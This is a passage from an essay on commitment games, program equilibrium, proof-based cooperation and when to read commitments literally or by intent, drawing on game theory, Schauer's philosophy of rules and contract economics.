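A commenter answered that refusing penalises the earlier decision to create an immovable opponent, as it does with the robot built to extract $9. If most such opponents were once agents who wanted an unfair share, others will come to suspect all of them. The post's author accepted that this might be right, though it would require an agent's refusal to influence minds too simple to simulate that agent. The author also became less certain that such races end fairly.

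### Commitments that refer to each other

In the $10 game, a player might commit to demanding "whatever the other side leaves". If both players do this, any division that adds up to $10 satisfies both commitments, so the commitments don't determine which division the players get. How such commitments interact is easier to see in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player has only two options. Suppose Ann commits to cooperating if and only if Ben does. The table compares what happens if Ben commits to matching Ann with what happens if he commits to doing the opposite.

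| Ann | Ben | If Ben is committed to matching | If Ben is committed to the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | Both keep their word | Ben breaks his |
| Cooperates | Betrays | Both break theirs | Ann breaks hers |
| Betrays | Cooperates | Both break theirs | Ann breaks hers |
| Betrays | Betrays | Both keep their word | Ben breaks his |

If two players each commit to doing what the other does, they can keep their commitments by both cooperating or by both betraying. If one commits to matching the other player, who commits to doing the opposite, they can't both keep their commitments.

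Knowing what the players meant helps with the first pair of commitments but not the second. In the first pair, Ann and Ben presumably made their commitments in order to cooperate, so reading them as intended favours cooperation, even though mutual betrayal also fits the words. In the second pair, Ann and Ben both said exactly what they meant, but their commitments can't both be carried out.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives both of these pairs and a commercial example. Two shops each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

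van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, study such cases in general. They call an outcome coherent if each player's condition justifies everything that player does in it, and they prove that a set of conditional strategies can have no coherent outcome, exactly one, or several. One player can cause the trouble alone. Someone who will cooperate if and only if she betrays has no coherent outcome against anybody. If both players will cooperate if and only if they themselves cooperate, all four outcomes are coherent. The three theorists don't regard this as a defect, since ordinary games can also have several equilibria. They also show that checking whether a coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that always gives the answer in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

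### Responding to the text instead of the act

The circle arises because each player's act depends on the other's. In 1971, Nigel Howard studied conditional commitments in the prisoner's dilemma and arranged them in levels. According to Kalai and colleagues, players at the lowest level choose acts, and players at each higher level choose responses to the rules one level down. Kalai and colleagues think the scheme's complexity may explain why it found few applications.

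Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, found a simpler way to avoid the circularity. Each player submits a computer program to play for her, and the programs can read each other. Ann's program cooperates if Ben's is identical to it, letter for letter, and otherwise betrays. Ben submits the same program, so both cooperate. The check isn't circular because it only compares the two texts, which are complete before either program acts.

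Neither player can gain by switching to another program. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both betray. If Ben submits a different program, Ann's program detects the different text and betrays, so Ben gets at most 2. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even if the two play only once.

Tennenholtz also proves a general theorem for games with any number of players. A player's threat value is the lowest payoff the others can hold her to when she responds as well as possible. Programs can support, as an equilibrium, any payoffs that the players could produce by choosing independently, possibly at random, as long as each player gets at least her threat value. If one player submits a different program, the others' programs punish her. Results like this are called folk theorems, after a similar result about repeated games. The theorem assumes an agreed programming language,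 programs that always halt, and a computer that lets each program read all the others.

The result removes the ambiguity from each pair of programs, but it doesn't determine which program a player should choose. In the $10 game, each player's threat value is $1, because a demand for $1 always succeeds and an opponent can always prevent a larger gain by demanding $9. So each of the nine divisions has a program that supports it. Suppose Ann submits the program for an equal split and Ben submits the one that gives him $8. Both commitments are definite, but they conflict over how to divide the money. Each program detects that the other's text differs from its own and demands $9 as punishment, so both players get nothing.

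Comparing texts is also a very literal way to read a commitment. Van der Hoek and colleagues point out that adding a few spaces to a program changes its text but not what it does. Ann's program would therefore betray Ben's if the two differed by a single space. They note that comparing what the programs do is difficult too, since no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run their opponents' programs rather than compare texts. Such programs respond in the same way to any two opponents that act alike.

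Kalai and colleagues replace programs with a more general notion, the commitment device. A device selects an act based on the other player's device, not on the act that device produces. Their example is a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate, and neither spouse can do better by hiring a tough one or appearing in person.

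Kalai and colleagues would require each shop's advertisement to consist of a posted price and a rule for responding to the other shop's posted price. If both shops post $500 and undercut the other's posted price by $50, both sell at $450. This restriction makes the prices definite and removes the contradiction, but it does so by changing what each shop promises. The original promise was meant to make a shop cheaper than its competitor, and here both charge the same price.

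Their main theorem concerns two-player games in which each player has finitely many options. For any such game, there is a set of devices whose equilibria produce every payoff the players could reach by coordinating their acts, provided each gets at least her threat value. The devices are voluntary. A player can instead play the original game, and the other player's device can't respond to which act she then chooses.

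Coordination makes a large difference in some games. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, an earlier version of the paper by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, considers two firms deciding whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone earns 10, a firm that stays out earns nothing, and if both enter, each earns 1. If each enters independently with probability *p*, each expects p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 10, which is at most about 2.78 (at p = 5/9). This is the highest equal payoff that Tennenholtz's theorem can give the two firms. If they could toss a coin to decide which of them enters, each would expect 5.

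The devices toss that coin without a referee. Each firm's device names a joint plan and a random number between 0 and 1. If the plans agree, the devices add the numbers and use the fractional part of the sum as the result of the lottery. As long as one firm picks its number at random, the other can't influence the result. If the plans differ, both devices fall back on punishment. Kalai and colleagues concede that the players therefore need "substantial coordination" to achieve anything better, and suggest a default plan, such as the one with the largest total payoff, as a possible remedy. That default wouldn't help in the $10 game, because all nine divisions have the same total.

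In *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, Peters and Szentes (2012) let players have private information and write contracts that depend on each other's contracts. Each contract is written in a formal language and determines an act from the other contracts' Gödel codes, which are numbers that encode their texts. Peters and Szentes characterise exactly which outcomes such contracts can support in equilibrium when the players don't randomise. The result is a folk theorem if the players have no private information, but if they do, the contracts generally support fewer outcomes than a central designer could.

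### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A program can also look for a mathematical proof of what the other program will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews this approach, which relies on a theorem by the logician Martin Löb and doesn't require identical code. Suppose Ann's and Ben's programs each cooperate if and only if there is a proof that the other does. By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.

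Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P is provable, there is a proof that Ben's program cooperates, so Ann's does, and there is a proof that Ann's cooperates, so Ben's does. The proof system can formalize this argument, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". By the theorem, it can then prove P. Both programs therefore find the proofs they search for and cooperate. When Ann and Ben simply committed to matching, mutual betrayal was as consistent as mutual cooperation, but requiring a proof rules it out.

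This argument assumes that both programs use the same sufficiently strong proof system, that the system proves only truths, and that the programs can search for as long as they need. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* describes the resulting cooperation as robust, but adds that such programs can still be exploited and are sensitive to how they are represented.

The pair that had no consistent outcome also gets one. Suppose Ann's program cooperates if and only if there is a proof that Ben's cooperates, and Ben's cooperates if and only if there is a proof that Ann's betrays. To prove that Ann's program betrays, the system would have to prove that there is no proof that Ben's cooperates. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove that anything is unprovable. So Ben's program finds no proof and betrays, and Ann's betrays too,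 even though Ben wanted to do the opposite of what Ann did.

All these methods require one side to be able to read the other's commitment. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing a commitment or source code may be impractical, and that commitments written in different forms may be incompatible. Private information is another obstacle. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* notes that earlier work had neglected it, and proves a folk theorem for devices that can also reveal private information conditionally.

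The theorists avoid contradictions by restricting the form a commitment may take. Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, explain that Kalai and colleagues, among others, limit the available contracts to prevent an infinite regress, and Peters and Szentes admit only contracts written in a formal language. None of the theorems depends on what someone meant a commitment to achieve. Two people who have both made the great commitment can't use these results until each has turned it into a particular program, device or contract, and the theorems don't determine which one. If Ann and Ben agree on Tennenholtz's program but Ben types an extra space, both programs defect, even though Ann and Ben meant them to cooperate.

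## When is it better to keep to the literal words?

Ann's and Ben's programs can't inspect what Ann or Ben intended, so they rely on each other's text. Similarly, people can often check the words of a commitment more easily than its purpose, so its author has a reason to keep to the words even when they fit the purpose badly.

### What the other side can see

The strength of this reason depends on who the other party is. The driver in the desert predicts what the traveller will do, so her words matter to him only if they change what she does.

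An ordinary counterpart can judge a commitment only by the announcement and by what he later sees the other party do. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of the United States, which has a public policy of never giving in to terrorists' ransom demands. Such an announcement puts the government's credibility at stake, which gives it a reason not to pay, but only if outsiders can tell when it has broken its word. Any payment plainly breaks "we never pay". The wording "we never pay if that would encourage more kidnapping" is closer to the purpose, but a government could pay and claim that these kidnappers were going to stop anyway. Few outsiders could prove otherwise, so this wording puts much less of the government's credibility at stake.

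Suppose a kidnapper gains $1,000,000 if the government pays and loses $200,000 if it doesn't. He expects to profit if he thinks the chance of payment is above one in six. If the plain wording leads him to estimate that chance at 10%, he won't take a hostage, but if the looser wording leads him to estimate it at 25%, he will, even if the government would have been equally firm under both. A predictor would have responded to the government's actual firmness instead.

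*Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that agents want to appear firm whatever their real policy, so listeners should discount agents' announcements. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling writes that in bargaining, "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". Being free to interpret one's own commitment can also mean being free to capitulate.

Departing from the literal words damages an agent's credibility when the departure favours the agent, because others can't tell an honest departure from a dishonest one. By contrast, the driver would hardly accuse the traveller of breaking her word because she paid his daughter at his request. Keeping to the literal words also has a weakness, since an opponent can read them and stop just short of what would trigger the commitment, as the rival does by building a weather station on the island instead of invading it.

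Sometimes only one side can predict the other. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions advanced AI systems that might predict human behaviour perfectly while remaining opaque to humans. Some people argue that this would favour humans, because the AI could verify the humans' commitments. The AI's commitments would have to rest on something humans could check, such as its announced words and its record of keeping them.

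### A rule its author wants followed and its follower should break

Keeping to the literal words can also protect an author from her own later mistakes, even when nobody else is watching. Legal philosophers have studied the general problem. In *Playing by the Rules*, Schauer (1991) defends a stricter use of rules than many legal theorists accept. He summarises his account in an article from the same year, *Rules and the Rule of Law*.

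On Schauer's account, a rule is a generalisation that people follow even where it fails to serve its purpose. A minimum driving age of 16 is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it also stops some responsible 15-year-olds. A restaurant's "no dogs" rule, taken literally, keeps out a guide dog and lets in a bear. Only someone who treats it as a rule of thumb would admit the guide dog and turn away the bear.

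The case for not correcting the mistakes a rule leads to is that people also make mistakes when they correct rules. Schauer imagines one procedure that leads to six mistakes in a thousand decisions and another that leads to ten. Suppose the first is following a rule blindly and the second is judging each case. The system's designer should then want people to follow the rule blindly. But a follower who correctly recognises one of the six mistakes still has good reason to depart from the rule. Schauer calls this the asymmetry of authority. It can be rational to impose a rule on someone even if it is irrational for her to obey it against her own best judgement.

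In *The Gap*, a reply to Schauer, Alexander (1991) considers this the central problem of rules. A rule may be ideal even though it lacks a justified exception, because people would misapply the exception too often. Alexander also asks why a fallible author should know better than a fallible follower, and suggests that the author may have more expertise or be deciding under better conditions.

An obvious repair is to write the follower's judgement into the rule: "Follow this rule unless the reasons against doing so outweigh the reasons for it, including the value of having the rule." Alexander replies that this would be almost useless as a rule, because followers would still decide each case by the judgement it was meant to replace. Schauer prefers a compromise in which people depart from a rule only when the reasons for departing are stronger by some margin. This reduces the number of cases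 in which a follower has to obey despite having better reason not to, but some remain. If the margin is 100 and the reasons for departing are stronger by 60, she still has to obey.

A commitment to do "whatever it would have been best to commit to" resembles the rule that Alexander rejects. It differs in requiring the later self to decide from the ex ante standpoint, so it can require her to pay when all her present reasons favour keeping the money. But she must still work out what that standpoint requires, and the commitment doesn't protect her from getting this wrong.

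A single agent can face this problem too, because she makes a commitment at one time and applies it at another. The diner adopts her one-glass policy in the afternoon and applies it with the bottle on the table. Schauer thinks it reasonable for someone to disable herself in advance because she may underestimate how often she errs, and Alexander says that the people we distrust are "ourselves in the role of rule-followers". But Schauer also says that rules have little or no role where the same decision-maker makes and applies them. He cites the philosopher David Lyons, who points out that someone who can make a rule as specific as she likes at the moment of acting will do just what she would have done without rules. The diner is in that position if her later self can rewrite the policy at the table, and the policy then has no effect on what she drinks.

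The diner's problem is that her later self may judge badly. Both her selves want a pleasant dinner and a productive evening, so they would agree about what to do in a power cut if her later self judged perfectly. The traveller's later self already has her ride, so she can disagree with her earlier self without making any mistake. Keeping to the literal words spares the diner a judgement she makes badly. It may not help the traveller, because the words "the driver" give her her best excuse for keeping the money.

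An authority can also punish people for departing from a rule. Schauer considers punishing every departure, including those that turn out well. His example is the American rule that excludes all illegally obtained evidence from court. But he expects most societies to find it hard to punish people whose departures turned out for the best, so he suggests punishing only those that turn out badly, but severely. If someone gains 10 by departing when she is right and loses 200 when she is wrong, she should depart only if she is more than about 95% sure she is right. Alexander objects that this may still permit too many unjustified violations, and that people will also be reluctant to punish honest mistakes. The diner's earlier self can't punish her, but she could leave a large deposit with a friend, who would keep it only if the departure turned out badly.

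Legal philosophers still disagree about how deep the conflict goes. Schauer (2005), in *Imposing Rules*, argues that the standpoints of those who impose rules and those who live under them differ considerably more than people usually realize. Hurd (2018), in *Larry Alexander and "the Gap"*, gives reasons to think the gap might yet be closed.

### When courts fill in what the parties left out

Contract economists have proved results that seem to favour interpretation. Shavell's *On the Writing and the Interpretation of Contracts* (2006) models two parties who agree about what they want but bear a cost for every term they write. A court then applies a "method of interpretation", a function that turns the written contract into the one the court enforces. The court can't observe what this pair wanted, but it knows how common each kind of pair is. The parties know the court's method when they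 write.

In Shavell's main example, a seller can make something from several materials. Conditions are normal with probability 80% and difficult with probability 20%. Material D is worth 22 to the parties in normal conditions and 8 in difficult ones, while material C is worth 18 and 12. Each term costs 2 to write. The parties want D in normal conditions and C in difficult ones, but if they write both terms they expect

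0.8 × 22 + 0.2 × 12 − 4 = 16.

If they simply write "use D", and the court enforces those words, they expect

0.8 × 22 + 0.2 × 8 − 2 = 17.2.

Under literal enforcement, they therefore write the simple contract and accept the wrong material in difficult conditions. If they could rely on the court to substitute C in those conditions, they would get 18 from the same two words.

Shavell proves that the best method of interpretation is always better than literal enforcement. In the proof, the court takes any term that some pair of parties would write and reads it into contracts that leave the matter blank. That pair can then leave the matter blank and save the cost of writing the term. Nobody else is worse off, because the others can still write what they wrote before. Shavell also proves that the best method gives each contract the reading that is best on average for the pairs who choose to write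 it. Parties should be free to opt out by marking a term as meant literally, since some of them want D in all conditions.

These proofs assume that the parties have the same information, that they don't renegotiate, that their words are unambiguous, and that the court has committed itself to its method. They also assume that interpretation costs nothing. Shavell grants in a note that literal enforcement may be better if interpretation has a cost. He also cites work by Bernstein on trade associations, which suggests that commercial parties generally want to avoid interpretation.

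An agent who makes a commitment to herself gets some of the same benefit. The traveller can think "I will pay the driver" without listing the driver's relatives, if her later self will fill in the rest sensibly. Her later self has an advantage over Shavell's court, because she may remember what she wanted when she made the commitment. But she may also gain $1,000 from her reading, and she can choose her method after she knows which one pays, whereas the court gains nothing from its choice of reading and follows a method announced in advance.

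Shavell also warns against excusing a party just because performance has become wasteful. Suppose a contract requires a delivery that would now cost far more than it is worth to the buyer. The parties may have chosen a strict term to encourage the buyer to invest beforehand. If so, the court should uphold the term and leave them to renegotiate. Like the traveller's resolution, the term has to be judged by what it achieved before the case arose.

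### When courts refuse to enforce what the parties meant

A court can sometimes improve matters by overriding a contract that both parties understood perfectly. *Should Courts Always Enforce What Contracting Parties Write?* (Anderlini, Felli and Postlewaite, 2010) models a seller who knows whether her product is good or bad and a buyer who knows only that the two are equally likely. The seller names a price, and the buyer accepts or refuses.

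Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good product is worth $100 to the buyer and costs $20 to make, a bad one is worth $30 and costs $50, and the two are equally likely. If the court enforces every contract, both kinds of seller ask $65, the product's average value to the buyer, and the buyer accepts. Half the time they trade a product that costs $20 more to make than it is worth, so their expected joint gain is 0.5 × $80 − 0.5 × $20 = $30.

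Now suppose the court announces that it will void any contract with a price above $45. A seller with a bad product would lose $5 at that price, so she drops out. The good product still sells, and the expected joint gain rises to $40. A seller who already knows that her product is good would rather the court enforce the $65 price, because she would then make $45 instead of $25. The court's policy is better only when judged from before the seller knew whether her product was good. Anderlini and colleagues describe the court as a commitment device for parties who couldn't make an agreement that early.

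Their result holds only if the seller has private information, the court announces its rule first, and voiding the contract leaves the seller no better off than if she hadn't traded. They acknowledge that a court would need to know a lot about the parties to set the right limit.

The model is another example of how much depends on the date from which we judge a commitment. It is not an argument for reading contracts by intent, because the parties wrote what they meant. The problem of the bad seller also does not arise for an agent who is only making a resolution to herself.

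The same three economists study a different reason to void contracts in *Courts of Law and Unforeseen Contingencies* (Anderlini, Felli and Postlewaite, 2006). A seller who dislikes risk makes a contract with a buyer who is indifferent to it. They know that something unexpected may change the seller's costs, but can't describe it well enough to put it in the contract. A court can recognise such an event afterwards and must then decide whether to void the contract. Voiding it insures the seller against a large loss. But if the parties expect the court to do this often, they have less reason to invest in the deal beforehand. The best court therefore voids contracts only when the unforeseen risk is large.

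The article compares this rule with American practice. In one case, a company had a contract to harvest timber on government land, and the government cancelled it after a fire on neighbouring property. The court upheld the cancellation. It asked whether the parties had considered the loss of the forest's ability to regenerate, not whether they should have.

An agent who binds herself might want similar insurance, and outsiders can often check the size of a loss more easily than a claim about intent. The insurance is safest against accidents like the fire, which didn't depend on anyone's policy. It is most dangerous when an opponent decides how large the loss will be. A kidnapper who learns that a government will abandon its refusal to pay when the loss is large enough can threaten something worse.

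### A comparison with invented numbers

These considerations combine in the case of the employer who promised to dismiss the night staff whenever more than $1,000 of stock went missing. The numbers that follow are invented.

If he keeps to his literal words, there is a 5% chance each year that a burst pipe or something similar will force him to dismiss innocent people, which would cost him $40,000, so his expected loss is $2,000 a year. Assume the staff believe he will always do as he said.

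If he goes by his intent, he spares the staff after a flood, but he sometimes mistakes a theft for an accident. Let *e* be the percentage of thefts that he wrongly excuses and *u* the percentage that the staff expect him to excuse. Suppose each percentage point of *e* costs him $300 a year, and each percentage point of *u* costs him $120 because it encourages theft. His expected loss is then

$300e + $120u.

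Ordinary staff see only the announcement and the occasional pardon, so they may suspect that he excuses 25% of thefts when he really excuses 2%. Staff who could predict him would expect exactly what he does, so *u* would equal *e*.

| Situation | Loss from literal reading | Loss from intended reading | Better reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary staff, he wrongly excuses 2% | $2,000 | $3,600 | Literal |
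| Ordinary staff, he never errs | $2,000 | $3,000 | Literal |
| Ordinary staff, he wrongly excuses 2%, accidents twice as likely | $4,000 | $3,600 | Intended |
| Staff who predict him, he wrongly excuses 2% | $2,000 | $840 | Intended |
| Staff who predict him, he wrongly excuses 10% | $2,000 | $4,200 | Literal |

With ordinary staff, he does better to keep to his literal words even if his judgement is perfect, because the staff can't see that it is. If he still excuses 2% of thefts, the intended reading is better only if he can persuade them that he excuses fewer than about 12%, or if his words misfire in more than 9% of years.

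If his staff can predict him, suspicion harms him only as much as his real errors warrant. The intended reading is better as long as he wrongly excuses fewer than about 4.8% of thefts. If he errs more often, he should keep to his literal words for Alexander's reason, that he can't trust himself with the exception. A later self who stands to gain from how she reads the commitment may well err that often.

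### Exceptions written in advance

The employer could avoid part of the choice by adding "unless fire or water destroyed the stock". The staff can check whether a pipe burst, so this exception weakens his credibility much less than a general claim to know theft when he sees it.

We can use Shavell's model to estimate how likely a case must be to justify writing an exception for it. Suppose it costs *a* to write a term now and *b* to prove later what the parties wanted, and that such proof would settle the matter. Proof is needed only if the case arises, so the expected cost of proof for a case with probability *p* is *pb*. Writing the term is cheaper if *p* is greater than *a/b*. If writing an exception costs $20 and proving the point later would cost $1,000, the employer should write exceptions for cases more likely than 2% and leave the rest for later.

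A list of exceptions can change how people read the cases it omits. Schauer mentions a legal maxim under which naming some things implies excluding the others. If the employer names only fire and water as exceptions, the staff may conclude that he would dismiss them over a clerical error. A thief may also learn to break a pipe to trigger the exception for water. And a long list, like the traveller's twenty excuses, may excuse its author too often.

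An author can also rule out exceptions in advance, as with the opt-out in Shavell's model. The diner might resolve to drink "one glass, even if I can't work". She is then telling her later self not to interpret the resolution, but the clause is only as good as her judgment when she wrote it. Shavell notes that borrowers who underestimate how far interest rates may rise could sign such a clause in a mortgage and lose a court's protection. Someone who commits herself on the day she first hears of updatelessness is in much the same position.

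### A named interpreter

The author can instead appoint someone else to decide what her commitment requires. The diner could ask the friend who holds her deposit to rule on power cuts. The friend doesn't want the second glass, and other people may trust the friend's ruling more than hers.

But the friend has to find out what the diner meant, and most of the evidence is in the diner's memory. An interpreter may also have their own interests. Anderlini and colleagues' paper on voiding contracts mentions economic models of judges who take bribes, dislike effort, or consider their own reputation when they rule. In the model with bribes, parties are less willing to write contracts with strong incentives, because such contracts give the losing side more reason to bribe the judge.

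Schauer doubts that judges are always better at revising rules than the people who wrote them, and thinks that whom to trust with revisions depends on the setting. The same applies to precommitments. An interpreter who knows the author well and gains nothing from the answer may improve on both her words and her later judgement, but one who merely holds the role may add new mistakes. The traveller in the desert has nobody to appoint as interpreter.

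### A delay before the commitment binds

A delay gives a commitment's author time to notice a mistake. A proposed protocol called Boomerang would build a delay into commitments made on a shared system, such as the Ethereum network or a powerful international body. Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period. Before the period ends, the author decides whether to keep or withdraw the commitment, and files the decision in a scrambled form that others can't read yet but can check later. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, which discourages the author from revealing it. Someone whose period ends later can make her decision depend on the decision of someone whose period ends earlier, but normally not the other way round.

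In the designer's example, Alice and Bob play chicken. Each loses 100 if they crash, and if only one swerves, the swerver loses 20 and the other gains 10. Alice commits to driving straight one second into the game, and Bob, who hasn't noticed, does the same a second later. Normally they would crash. A one-minute delay gives Bob time to see the clash, and he files a decision to withdraw if Alice doesn't. Alice keeps her commitment, so she gains 10 and Bob loses 20. Another rule lets them bargain during the delay. Bob can offer to stop, declare Alice the braver driver and pay her 1 if she stops too, in which case she gains 11 and he loses only 1.

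The protocol doesn't end the race to commit, since Alice still benefits from having been first. Bob could also insist on driving straight, perhaps to build a reputation for ruthlessness. The protocol works only if people can't easily commit elsewhere, and its designer thinks the hardest part is persuading everyone to use it. Someone could get around the secrecy by announcing a decision publicly and paying a reliable agent to file it.

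A delay is also a poor way to find gaps in the wording. The decisions filed under the protocol are formal statements, so the system applies them literally, and an author can withdraw a bad one only if she notices the problem in time. A minute's delay might have saved Alice and Bob from a crash, but it would hardly have helped the traveller, who had no reason to think about the driver's daughter until reaching the city.
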